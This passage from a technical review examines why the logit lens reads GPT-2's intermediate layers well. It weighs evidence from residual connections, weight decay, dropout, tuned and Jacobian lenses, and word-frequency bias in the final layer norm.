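The argument is much weaker against slow rotation. A rotation of 2 degrees needs an update only 3.5% as long as the state, and 48 such rotations in the same plane add up to 96 degrees, past perpendicular. Belrose and colleagues found that representations drift from layer to layer in another model.

Residual connections also don't determine when a prediction enters the stream. A model could compute in directions that hardly affect the logits and add its prediction only in the last block. Its layers would all share the same coordinates, but the lens would still show nonsense until the end. Nostalgebraist needed the second reason to explain why guesses appear early.

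### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. It works almost like L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Nostalgebraist argued that this favours many small changes over one big one, because a sum of squares is smaller than the square of the sum. A change of size 1 made by one block has a penalty of 1² = 1, while the same change split evenly across 48 blocks has a penalty of 48 × (1/48)² = 1/48, or about 0.02.

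But this calculation squares the updates, whereas weight decay penalises the squared weights. This matters because both parts of a block produce their updates through two matrices in a row, one that reads from the state and one that writes the result back. In the simplest case, the update is the product of two weights. The penalty for a product of 1 is smallest when both weights are 1, and the penalty for a product of 1/48 is smallest when both are 1/√48, which makes each square 1/48.

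| | If the penalty fell on the update | If it falls on two weights whose product is the update |
|---|---|---|
| One block makes a change of 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 48 blocks each make a change of 1/48 | 48 × (1/48)² = 1/48 | 48 × (1/48 + 1/48) = 2 |

The saving disappears in the second column. Real blocks are more complicated, since the MLP applies a non-linear function between its two matrices and attention weights depend on the text. Still, the post's arithmetic doesn't establish that weight decay favors gradual change.

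How OpenAI applied weight decay to GPT-2 is also uncertain. For the first GPT, Radford and colleagues used a modified form of L2 regularisation with a strength of 0.01 on all weights except biases and gains. The GPT-2 paper doesn't mention weight decay, but it says the model "largely follows the details" of the first GPT, with a few modifications. GPT-2 therefore probably had weight decay too.

The GPT-2 paper describes a different reason to expect small updates, which the post leaves out. Radford and colleagues multiplied the starting weights of the residual layers by 1/√N, where N is the number of those layers, because outputs accumulate along the stream. The sum of N random updates grows roughly as √N, so this factor keeps the total about the same size at any depth. If N counts the attention part and the MLP separately, it is 96 in the largest model, and the factor is about 0.1. Each block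 therefore changed the state only a little at the start of training, although nothing forced the updates to stay small.

If states change bit by bit from input to output, as the post proposes, the early layers should look like the input and the late ones like the output, with a gradual switch in the middle. Nostalgebraist expected this but found that the input seemed to vanish after the first block, which the post doesn't explain.

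### Do the updates point towards a better prediction?

Jastrzębski and colleagues, who studied image classifiers, gave a different argument for why residual networks should refine a guess step by step, a process they called iterative inference. Belrose and colleagues repeat their derivation and point out that it applies to any network with residual connections.

Let loss(h) be the training penalty that results from applying the model's final classifier directly to a state h. For a middle state this is the penalty on an early exit, as in the logit lens. Let gₗ be the gradient of this loss at hₗ, the direction in which a small change to the state raises the loss fastest. If the updates are small, then

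loss(h₄₈) ≈ loss(hₗ) + uₗ₊₁ · gₗ + uₗ₊₂ · gₗ₊₁ + … + u₄₈ · g₄₇

Training lowers the left-hand side. To a first approximation, it can do this by making the dot products on the right negative, so that each update points against the gradient. Each block would then improve the prediction read from the state at that depth.

The derivation leaves room for exceptions. It drops terms that grow with the square of the updates, so it is unreliable for a block that changes the state a lot. Training also rewards only a low loss after the last block, so one block can raise the early-exit loss if what it writes helps later blocks lower it by more.

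Belrose and colleagues therefore ran Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 blocks and 6.9 billion weights, on about 16 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. They computed the cosine similarity between each block's update and the gradient. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. At every layer it was negative at least 95% of the time, as expected from the argument. Jastrzębski and colleagues had also found consistently negative values in an image classifier, especially in its final stage.

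The cosine between an update and the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, so at most 0.25% of the update's squared length lay along the gradient. The rest may have carried information for later blocks or other positions, or had no effect on the prediction.

To check that the small cosines weren't noise, Belrose and colleagues drew 250 random vectors of the same length as the real ones (8,388,608 entries) and compared them in pairs. Only 5% of the random pairs had a cosine below −0.0006, while nearly all the measured cosines were below that. This rules out chance, but the baseline is easy to beat because a trained model's states are far from random.

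The size of the vectors also affects what the 95% means. Each vector contains 4,096 numbers for each of 2,048 tokens, so each cosine describes a whole passage, not a single token. The updates at individual positions could often point the wrong way while the cosine for the passage is still negative. The experiment shows that Pythia's blocks tend to improve the prediction on average, but not that each guess gets better at each step. It also doesn't cover GPT-2.

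### Removing one block at a time

Another test in the same appendix bears more directly on the rotation. Belrose and colleagues replaced each of Pythia's 32 blocks in turn with the identity, so that the state passed through unchanged, and measured perplexity, a standard score for how badly a model predicts text. Only the first block was crucial. Removing any other raised perplexity by an amount they call nearly imperceptible.

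Pythia still performs well when one of its blocks is removed, so neighbouring blocks must use nearly the same coordinates. If block 20 rotated the state by a large angle and block 21 expected the rotated version, removing block 20 would leave block 21 and every later block with a state in the wrong coordinates. Image classifiers with residual connections also tolerate losing a block, but Belrose and colleagues note that those without them don't.

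A model whose coordinates drifted slowly from block to block would still pass this test, because skipping a 2-degree rotation leaves the next block's input almost right. The result also doesn't show whether the shared coordinates match those of the unembedding, since twenty neighbouring blocks can use nearly the same coordinates and still differ from the last block.

### GPT-Neo, a residual model the lens can't read

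The plain logit lens fails on GPT-Neo, even though GPT-Neo is an open-source alternative to GPT-2 and GPT-3 with the same basic design. It has residual connections, and Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo* documentation gives tied weights as the default.

The tuned lens finds sensible words in layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B where the plain lens doesn't, so the guesses aren't simply missing. The tuned lens's fitted correction can recover a state whose coordinates differ from the final layer's, which suggests that GPT-Neo partly resembles the model in nostalgebraist's thought experiment.

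GPT-Neo therefore shows that residual connections and tied weights are not enough to make the lens work. It is a weaker test of the second reason, because it is unclear whether its developers used weight decay. Belrose and colleagues report other exceptions. In BLOOM, a large multilingual model, and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta, they found that the lens's top guess is often the input token in more than half of the layers. Those models are closer than GPT-2 to what nostalgebraist had expected of the early layers.

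#### A constant in every embedding

One proposed difference between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo is that GPT-Neo's embeddings share a large constant vector. In an informal measurement, the rows of its embedding matrix had an average length of 11.4 and their mean had a length of 11, so the part that distinguishes one token from another has a length of only about 3. Two random rows have an average cosine similarity of 0.93, compared with about 0.22 in GPT-2 Small. Subtracting the mean row from each brings GPT-Neo's average similarity close to zero.

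To see what such a constant does to the lens, write each row as W[k] = c + d(k), where c is the shared part and d(k) belongs to token k alone. The score of token k for a normalised state z is then

W[k] · z = c · z + d(k) · z

The first term is the same for every token, so it drops out in the softmax. The constant does no harm in the unembedding.

The part that all the embeddings share, c, can distort the scores when it is in the state. Because the weights are tied, every position starts with c in its stream, which adds d(k) · c to the score of each token k. Before normalisation, the input token gets about 3 × 3 = 9 points for matching itself. Another token whose own part has a cosine of 0.3 with c gets about 0.3 × 3 × 11, or 10 points, whatever the input was. A few such tokens can therefore score highest at every position. This fits the informal finding that GPT-Neo's embeddings all decode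 to the same token, while GPT-2's decode to the input token.

The constant could explain the failure at middle layers too only if it stayed in the residual stream until the last blocks cancelled it. That would account for nostalgebraist's finding that keeping the last block helps, but so would any other large change of coordinates near the end. The tuned lens's success doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the tuned lens fits a matrix and a constant together. Fitting the constant alone would be a better test.

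The constant may also be a clue about weight decay. It makes up about 93% of the squared size of the embedding matrix, so a penalty like the first GPT's, which covered the embeddings, would have pushed it strongly toward zero. Perhaps GPT-Neo's training penalised weights only lightly, or the constant was useful enough to remain despite the penalty.

#### Training without dropout

The other proposed difference is dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers in a network to zero during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Radford and colleagues trained the first GPT with a dropout rate of 10% on the embeddings, on the attention and on what each part adds to the stream. Hugging Face lists all three rates as zero by default for GPT-Neo. These defaults fit the common belief that GPT-Neo was trained without dropout, but they don't prove it.

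Part of the post's argument survives, because dropout could matter. Dropout acts on the updates themselves, so the sum of squares applies to it directly. At a dropout rate of 10%, the surviving numbers are scaled up by 1/0.9, and a change of size 1 made by one block has a random error of about 0.33. If 48 blocks each contribute 1/48, their errors partly cancel, and the total error is about 0.05. Dropout therefore favors models that build up their predictions over many blocks.

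This remains a conjecture. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo also differ in their training text and attention, since every other block of GPT-Neo attends only to the last 256 tokens. Testing the conjecture would require two models that differ only in dropout.

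## Do GPT-2's guesses sharpen steadily from layer to layer?

The 2020 post claimed that GPT-2's readings converge gradually on its final output. This could mean that the average distribution over many tokens gets closer to the final one at each layer, that GPT-2's final top guess usually ranks high by the middle of the network, or that every token follows a smooth path of its own.

Researchers have since tested these claims on thousands or millions of tokens. On average, the readings improve with depth, but unevenly. The final guess ranks high by the middle layers in phrases that GPT-2 has memorised, but it climbs more gradually in ordinary text. The readings for single tokens often don't improve smoothly.

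### The average over many tokens

Belrose and colleagues tested the GPT-2 models on a random sample of 16.4 million tokens from the Pile's validation set and scored each layer by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average training penalty per token. They calculated the penalty from the layer's reading instead of the final output. Lower perplexity is better, and a layer that always gave the right token a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50.

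They compared the plain logit lens with their tuned lens, which decodes a middle state as

tunedₗ(k) = W[k] · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Here Aₗ is the learned change of coordinates for layer l and bₗ is the learned constant. At first they have no effect, so the tuned lens starts out identical to the plain one. Training adjusts them for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's output and GPT-2's final output.

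Belrose and colleagues report that the readings strongly tended to converge smoothly across the models they tested, with lower perplexity at each successive layer. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the plain lens in every model family, including GPT-2, for which they published curves but not numbers. They still considered the plain lens adequate for GPT-2.

Perplexity measures how well a layer predicts the text, while the 2020 post measured how far a layer was from GPT-2's final output. The two are closely related. If the next tokens occurred exactly as often as GPT-2's final probabilities imply, then

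average penalty at layer l − average penalty at the last layer = average KL(final ‖ layer l)

Real text doesn't follow GPT-2's probabilities exactly, so a layer could in principle predict the text better while moving away from GPT-2's own output.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured the KL divergence directly by applying the plain lens after every block of all four GPT-2 sizes, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, on one million tokens from the Pile. The divergence fell very little in the early to middle layers, then much faster from about the halfway point, a change they call a phase transition. The decline was steeper and smoother in GPT-2 than in Pythia.

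They tentatively explain this with four stages. In the earliest blocks, attention combines neighbouring tokens into whole words and names. The next blocks build features of the text without turning them into a prediction. In the second half, many components convert those features into candidate tokens. The last few blocks sharpen the result by removing features that are no longer useful.

As part of their evidence, Lad and colleagues multiplied each MLP unit's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the unit affects. Units that strongly raise a few tokens appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85% of the depth. Units that strongly lower a few tokens outnumber them in the final layers.

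The flat first half may partly reflect the lens, since the plain version misses predictions that are in different coordinates from the final layer's. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues tested this on the largest GPT-2 in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023). They took a random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and used linear regression to find, for each layer, the matrix that best converts that layer's state into the final state. Then they decoded the converted states from 3,000 other sentences and counted how often the top guess matched GPT-2's own.

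In the early layers, the converted states matched GPT-2's final top guess 28% to 45% of the time. They beat the plain lens by more than 20 percentage points up to block 44 of 48, so the plain lens must have matched less than 25% of the time in the early layers. Some of the progress that Lad and colleagues didn't see was therefore already there, in a form that the plain lens can't decode. How much is hard to say, because a fitted matrix can also learn which words commonly follow which, so some of the matches may come from the matrix rather than from GPT-2's states.

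The results were similar in the other three sizes of GPT-2, and the four models' curves largely overlapped when Yom Din and colleagues plotted agreement against relative depth. The matrices depend somewhat on the text used to fit them. In the 24-block model, fitting them on Wikipedia and testing them on news sentences, or the reverse, reduced agreement by an average of 5.5% and 8% across layers, respectively.

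Lad and colleagues deleted single blocks and swapped neighbouring ones, and their results also suggest that the middle blocks make small, similar changes. Deleting or swapping the first block was catastrophic, but the middle blocks tolerated both well, and swapping did less harm than deleting. They suspect that GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia partly because OpenAI trained it with dropout. This fits the conjecture that dropout spreads predictions over many blocks.

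*No Free Swap* (2026) extends the swapping to all 276 pairs of blocks in GPT-2 Medium, using 100 prompts of 128 tokens. Most pairs among layers 3 to 12 were nearly interchangeable, with a KL divergence below 0.10 between the original and altered outputs, while layer 0 and the last layers differed most from the others. This is consistent with the middle layers repeating roughly the same refinement. But it doesn't test whether the guesses sharpen steadily, because layers that build features without changing the prediction could be interchangeable too.

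### Is the final guess near the top by mid-depth?

GPT-2's eventual choice could rank high long before it ranks first. Results from the linear maps give this some support. In the early layers of the largest GPT-2, the top guess from a converted state was among GPT-2's final top five guesses 52% to 74% of the time, and among its final top ten 62% to 82% of the time.

These figures measure the reverse of what the 2020 rank chart showed. The chart gave the rank of GPT-2's final top guess in a middle layer's list, while Yom Din and colleagues measured the rank of the middle layer's top guess in the final list. A middle layer's top guess could end up tenth in the final list even if that layer ranked the final top guess 500th. The measurements show only that early top guesses often rank high in GPT-2's final list.

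Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, tracked the same quantity as the chart. They removed the last word from 814 English idioms, such as "there's no such thing as a free lunch", and asked the model to supply it. They had filtered out idioms that a model could complete by guessing, so a correct answer probably came from memory. GPT-2 Medium completed 364 of the idioms and GPT-2 Large completed 392. At each layer, they recorded the rank and probability of the word the model finally chose, and averaged both over the idioms.

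For the memorised idioms, the final word rose in rank long before its probability increased much. Its average rank started at about 6,000 in GPT-2 Medium and about 3,000 in GPT-2 Large. By layer 20 of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers, the word was near the top of the ranking, but its average probability was still below 0.1. The probability then climbed steeply to more than 0.6 by the end.

An average rank near the top is strong evidence, because a few words ranked in the thousands would have moved it far from the top. The early averages are less informative for the same reason. When Haviv and colleagues sorted the medium model's idioms into seven groups, 55% were in a group whose final words ranked fairly high from the start.

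They also tested whether the early layers affect the output. On 100 memorised idioms, they set parts of the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Medium to zero, in up to three consecutive blocks at a time. Doing this in the first ten or so blocks often changed the word that the model chose. In the upper blocks, it rarely changed the word but lowered its probability by as much as 33%. The early rise in rank is therefore not just an artifact of the lens.

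Idioms with one possible ending are an unusual kind of text. Haviv and colleagues saw rank and probability improve more gradually, without two clear phases, on idioms the model got wrong and on short Wikipedia passages, and the final probability averaged only about 0.2. Their plots of average rank at each layer show a clear gap in the upper layers between memorised idioms and other text, including the Wikipedia passages. The post's claim about rank therefore holds well for memorised phrases but less clearly for ordinary text.

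A token can also rank high before the model's guess has settled. Yom Din and colleagues tried stopping GPT-2 Medium early whenever the top token's probability exceeded the runner-up's by a set margin. With the plain lens, they could skip an average of only 1.4 of the 24 blocks while still agreeing with the full model 95% of the time. With the linear maps, they could skip 3.3.

### One token at a time

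A smooth average doesn't require smooth paths. Suppose four tokens pass through a network of four blocks, and each jumps from 8 bits of KL divergence to zero at a different block:

| After block | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

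The average falls by exactly 2 bits at every block, even though no individual token loses 2 bits at any block. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averages over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

GPT-2's top guess settles at very different depths for different tokens. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski et al. (2024) applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2 on 60,000 tokens from 100 news texts and recorded the layer after which each position's top guess no longer changed. In one passage, the final top guess was "artist" both after "wanted" and after "the", but it settled at layer 25 in one case and at layer 40 in the other. Their analysis excludes tokens that settle in the last 15% of the layers.

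The high-ranking tokens tend to settle in order, the top one first, then the runner-up, and so on. Lioubashevski and colleagues think that GPT-2 determines each token as a separate task and switches to the next when one is done. Their evidence is that a simple classifier trained on the hidden states could tell which of five tasks a layer was on with 91.4% accuracy, against 20% by chance.

But the same order appeared in an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, where the classifier reached 86.1%, compared with 33.3% by chance. A likely reason is that the highest of many random scores is usually further ahead of the second than the second is of the third, so small changes from later blocks can reorder the lower ranks more easily than they can replace the top guess. A top guess that settles before the last layer therefore isn't by itself evidence that GPT-2 has worked out an answer.

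*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models, including the largest GPT-2, on Wikipedia text. Between 60% and 80% of the top guesses in early layers, which are mostly common words, had changed by the final layer. The other 20% to 40% were unchanged, close to the 28% to 45% that Yom Din and colleagues found with a different decoder.

The layer at which a token becomes one of GPT-2's top guesses depends partly on the kind of token. Gupta and colleagues found that punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" reach the top ranks earlier than nouns, verbs and adjectives. When the answer to a factual question has several tokens, as in "New York City", the first token takes the most layers and the rest appear much sooner. Words that GPT-2 copies from earlier in the text can also appear in very late layers.

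A guess can also reach the top, lose its place and regain it. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, gave GPT-2 Small questions along with three or five documents, one of which contained the answer. The right answer usually first reached the top in the middle or later layers, but it took more layers to stay there, especially when the relevant document was in the middle of the input. The preprint covers only one task and the smallest GPT-2 model, with ten runs, and Kongmanee calls the results preliminary. It therefore shows little more than that such reversals occur.

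Some changes that look abrupt may come from steady growth in a word's logit. Suppose the right word has one serious rival, starts 6 logits behind it at block 12 and gains 1 logit on it at every block. Its probability is 0.2% at block 12, 12% at block 16, 50% at block 18, 88% at block 20 and 99.8% at block 24, so about three quarters of the rise occurs in four of the twelve blocks. The steep climb in probability for memorised idioms could have the same cause. A change of top guess can also look more abrupt than it is, since two nearly equal tokens can swap places after a tiny change in their scores.

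The probability of GPT-2's final word can also fall from one layer to the next. Haviv and colleagues repeated their analysis with 17,855 factual statements, of which GPT-2 Medium completed 786 correctly. For these, the average probability of the final word rose rapidly from layer 16, then dropped from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers, so it must have fallen for many individual tokens. The researchers suggest that the prompts had several reasonable endings. In 82 of 100 cases that they checked by hand, the model's top five included more than one correct continuation. On this reading, the last layers lowered the probability of one word because other words were also right.

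## Are the early guesses GPT-2's own, or made by the decoding?

All the readings described so far use the final layer norm and the unembedding, which were trained on the last block's output. When applied to the state after block 5, they may favour certain words for reasons unrelated to what the first five blocks computed. An early guess such as "the" or "massive" could therefore come from the state, from these decoding steps, or from both.

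Course notes from Northeastern University raise this worry about models whose middle layers decode to English when the prompt is in another language. The unembedding was trained mostly on English text, so it might turn any vector into English tokens more readily than into tokens from other languages. The notes add that the model might never use these English representations even if they are real. With GPT-2, this worry applies mainly to very common words.

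### Measuring a decoder's preferences

Belrose and colleagues call a lens biased if it systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does. Let p(v) be the probability that the final layer gives to token v, averaged over every position in a large body of text, and let qₗ(v) be the lens's average at layer l. An unbiased lens has qₗ(v) = p(v) for every token. The size of the bias is

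bias at layer l = KL(p ‖ qₗ)

The 2020 charts compare two distributions at a single position, whereas this formula compares two averages. An invented example with only two tokens, "the" and "world", and only two positions shows the difference:

| Probability of "the" | After "Hello" | After "all over" | Average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | – |
| Lens that ignores the text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
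| Lens that underrates "the" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.13 bits |

A lens can have low bias without extracting any information from the state. The lens that ignores the text is unbiased, but it gives the same prediction at both positions. The biased lens distinguishes the two positions, and its average KL divergence from the final output is lower, at 0.17 bits against 0.28.

Bias does matter if the readings are treated as opinions that GPT-2 revises. *interpreting GPT* describes the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step. A rational forecaster can't know in advance which way its own opinion will move, because it would already have changed it. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with bets. Suppose the lens at layer 10 gives "the" an average probability of 1%, but "the" is the next token 5% of the time. If a ticket pays a dollar when the next token is "the" and is priced at the layer-10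 probability, a buyer pays 1 cent on average and gets back 5. The buyer can profit without reading the text, so the layer-10 probabilities can't be the beliefs of a rational agent. The bias may still come from the decoder rather than from GPT-2's hidden states.

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even though they kept the model's last block in the decoder. This means the lens gives too little probability to the tokens the final layer uses, typically by a factor of 16 to 32. For comparison, they found that the final output of a Pythia model with 160 million weights had a bias of 0.0068 bits, a factor of about 1.005, relative to that of a Pythia model with 12 billion.

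They give no such figure for GPT-2, and GPT-Neo is a poor stand-in because the plain lens barely works on it. Mathematically, the bias at a layer can never exceed the average KL divergence between the lens output at that layer and the final output. That divergence falls quickly in the second half of GPT-2, so the bias must become small towards the end. In the first half, where the post's "shallow guesses" are, the bias could be large.

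### A decoder fitted to each layer

The tuned lens is meant to remove the bias with a learned matrix and constant for each layer. Belrose and colleagues found reasons to think a change of coordinates is necessary. Hidden states often have a few dimensions with very large variance, spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from there on. Even with those two removed, the statistics drift gradually with depth. In general, the statistics also often change sharply at the last layer, the one the plain decoder was built for.

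Belrose and colleagues trained their lens to match the model's final output because a probe trained on real next tokens could pick up knowledge of English that the model lacks. But the lens can still learn how states at layer 10 usually develop by the last layer, and layer 10 itself may not contain that information.

They ran two causal tests of whether the lens uses the same information as the model. In one, on a Pythia model with 410 million weights, they looked for the directions in the layer 18 state whose erasure changed the tuned lens's output most. They erased one direction at a time by replacing the state's component along it with its average value. They then erased the same directions in the model's own state, let the remaining blocks run and measured the change in the real output. The directions ranked similarly by their effect on the lens and on the model, with a rank correlation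 of 0.89. They found no direction that had a large effect on the lens's output but little effect on the model's.

In the other test, on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the changes also go the same way. At one token, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with those from an unrelated text, then compared the resulting shift in the lens's reading with the shift in the model's output. The two shifts matched better at later layers, and at every layer they matched somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the plain one.

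These tests, neither of which covers GPT-2, are good evidence that the tuned lens reads features that later blocks use. They are weaker evidence about what those features mean at the layer where the lens finds them. For example, a state might encode that the text is about biology, and both the lens and the later blocks might turn that into "receptor" even though the word isn't present at that layer.

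*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), which studies whether the language model Llama-2 passes through English on its way to an answer in another language, rejects the tuned lens for a related reason. Training a tuned lens rewards turning an English-like middle state into the final, non-English token, which would "optimize away" the signal the study was looking for. Likewise, if a GPT-2 state at layer 12 held "oreceptor" and such states usually ended as "oregressive", a well-trained lens would tend to show "oregressive". The software's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, describes the output as the best prediction that can be made from the middle state, but the model itself may not have made that prediction.

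The pull towards the final answer isn't complete, however. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens on prompts that contain worked examples with wrong answers, which mislead the model. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy under the lens peaked at around 40% to 45%, then fell to the level of random guessing at the last layer. The lens thus showed correct intermediate answers that later layers replaced. The lens can learn what the later blocks do when they follow a common pattern, but it had little chance to learn this change because ordinary text contains few prompts of this kind.

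### "Shallow guesses" or word frequencies?

Gupta and colleagues quantified the refinement that the post described by measuring how common the early guesses are. They ranked each model's tokens by frequency in English Wikipedia and sorted them into four groups. The ten most common tokens make up 23% to 25% of the text, the next 90 16% to 20%, the next 900 16% to 21%, and the remaining tens of thousands 35% to 40%. Gupta and colleagues then cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and recorded which group the tuned lens's top guess came from at each layer.

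In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final ones. Almost 80% of the early guesses of these common tokens had changed by the last layer. The group of rarest tokens made up about 10% of the early guesses, and nearly all of those changed. The paper plots a similar trend for the largest GPT-2 but doesn't state the percentages.

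Gupta and colleagues conclude that the early layers make statistical guesses. At that depth, attention has gathered little context, and the best guess without context is a common word. But the same reasoning applies to the lens. Suppose a state carries no usable information about the next token, so that the lens can do no better than give one fixed distribution q at every position. Its training penalty is the average of KL(final ‖ q) over all positions, and the q that makes this smallest is

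q(k) = average of the final probability of token k

A lens trained on states that are useless for predicting the next word would learn to predict words roughly by their frequency. It would therefore produce common words even if no block in GPT-2 had made them more likely.

Counting top guesses also makes the preference look stronger than it is. "The" makes up only 4% to 5% of the tokens in the text. If a lens always returned exactly the word frequencies, its top guess would be the same common token at 100% of positions, but with a probability of around 5%. A guess that weak is closer to no prediction at all, so it is unsurprising that later layers overturn it.

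Gupta and colleagues checked for an artefact on Pythia 6.9B. The tuned lens's average probability for each token matched the final layer's, while the plain lens gave common tokens far too little probability in the early layers. This shows that the tuned lens has low bias, as its training intends, but the lens that ignores the text in the example above would also pass this check. They also argue that an artefact of the training penalty would appear at every layer, since the penalty is the same at each. But a fallback on word frequency should fade as the states carry more information, so it would also produce the observed pattern.

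Gupta and colleagues' other check is more convincing. They retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the penalty cut by a factor of 1,000, to about the level of a much rarer token. If the lens were only falling back on token frequency, it should then have given "the" very little probability, but "the" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. So something other than its weight in training favours "the". It could be the early states, as Gupta and colleagues believe. It could also be the model's final norm and unembedding, which the tuned lens retains, or the other common words, whose weight in training was unchanged and which may push similar tokens up with them.

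With the plain lens, they instead saw tokens from the rarest group dominate the early layers. They attribute this to the plain lens's failure to decode early states and point out that this group contains by far the most tokens. The early states are the same in both cases, so whether the early guesses are mostly common or mostly rare tokens depends on the decoder.

The tuned lens has better support on GPT-2 at later depths. Gupta and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions with the options A to D and film-review questions with the answers "positive" and "negative". They took the state from a review question, at the position where the answer was due, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was working on a multiple-choice question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but at a late layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The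 experiment doesn't use a lens, yet the switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options at the top of its list. This match held for the largest GPT-2, Pythia 6.9B and Llama2-7B but not for Llama3-8B. So in GPT-2, the tuned lens can locate the depth at which the kind of answer is settled. This result isn't evidence about common words in the first few layers.

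### A decoder built from average effects

The Jacobian lens, introduced by Anthropic researchers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also converts each layer's state with a matrix, but nobody trains this matrix to reproduce the output. The researchers compute how a tiny change to the state at one position would alter the last layer's states at that position and all later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix Jₗ for each layer, and decode with

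W[k] · norm(Jₗhₗ)

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, the new lens is the same as the plain logit lens. The paper claims that the new lens finds meaningful content in earlier layers where the plain one doesn't, although its readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model. The paper's main examples come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model than GPT-2. The new lens is meant to find words that a state makes the model more likely to say at any later point, not just next.

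An informal test in September 2026 compared the plain lens with the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 Small and Medium. It recorded the median rank that each lens gave to GPT-2's own top next token on 60 new prompts. In the small model, the plain lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers, with median ranks between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's median ranks were in the thousands at early layers. In the medium model, the Jacobian lens ranked the token higher at one of 23 layers, by a single place. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, the task it was designed for.

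The result fits the view that GPT-2 suits the plain lens unusually well, but it is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens. The tester is a self-described beginner who used AI to help write all the code, and who fitted the matrices on 30 sequences, later 150, instead of 1,000. Two checks on the code came out well: with an identity matrix it reproduced the plain lens exactly, and its derivatives agreed with a direct numerical test. The fit was still unstable, because changing one setting improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408. The write-up also says that the disadvantage on later tokens widened in the medium model, but its own figures put the gap at about 8 to 9 nats in the small model and 5 to 7 in the medium one. (A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm has base e, about 1.44 bits.)

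One failed variant shows how easily word frequency can distort such comparisons. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in each Jacobian matrix, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it produced only nine different top guesses, all filler such as commas and spaces. GPT-2's top guess is often a common token, so a lens that ranks common tokens highly scores well whatever the prompt.

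### How much of the frequency comes from the final norm?

Part of the preference for common words comes from β, the offset in GPT-2's final layer norm, which adds a fixed score W[k] · β to each token k. McCormick (2025), in a tutorial on GPT-2's internals, reports that this score is highest for words like "the" and "and" and lowest for word fragments and odd tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". He filters out tokens at both extremes because they are so often the closest match to whatever vector he decodes.

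In the September 2026 test, the scores had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of each token's frequency. Removing them worsened the plain lens's median rank at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small from 43 to 910, so these scores, which are the same for every text, account for much of the earliest layer's apparent success. Rank 910 is still in the top 2% of the vocabulary, so the state contributes something. The Jacobian lens worsened from 2,759 to 40,992 at the same layer. That is much worse than the roughly 25,000 a random order would give, which is another reason to doubt the lens's fit.

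Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied the same offset more carefully in all four sizes of GPT-2. They ran 5,000 sequences from an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, averaged the model's final predictions, and measured the KL divergence between that average and the word frequencies of the training text, with and without β. They also measured perplexity on human-written text.

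| GPT-2 size | Divergence from word frequency, with β | Without β | Perplexity, with β | Without β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

The small model depends heavily on β to get word frequencies right, but the two largest hardly do. GPT-2 XL's preference for common words must therefore come mostly from what the blocks write into the stream, or from the rest of the decoder. This somewhat supports the idea that the larger models' blocks supply frequency information themselves, though the measurements cover only the last layer. The jump from 43 to 910 comes from the small model, where β is strongest, so it probably overstates the effect in the model nostalgebraist studied.

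According to a note in the post, its decoder seems to have left β out. Even with β included, adding the same scores everywhere couldn't make "oreceptor" the top guess after "aut" and "million" the top guess after "175". That difference has to come from the states, however imperfectly the decoder renders them.

Odd early guesses such as "Garland" are more doubtful. Leaving β out of the decoder removes a push towards common words, and Gupta and colleagues found rare tokens on top in early layers even when the decoder included the whole norm. Decoding the same layer for many unrelated texts is one way to check a suspicious word. If "Garland" keeps appearing, it reflects the decoder or something all the states share, not a guess about a particular sentence.

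## Does GPT-2 discard the input token after the first block?

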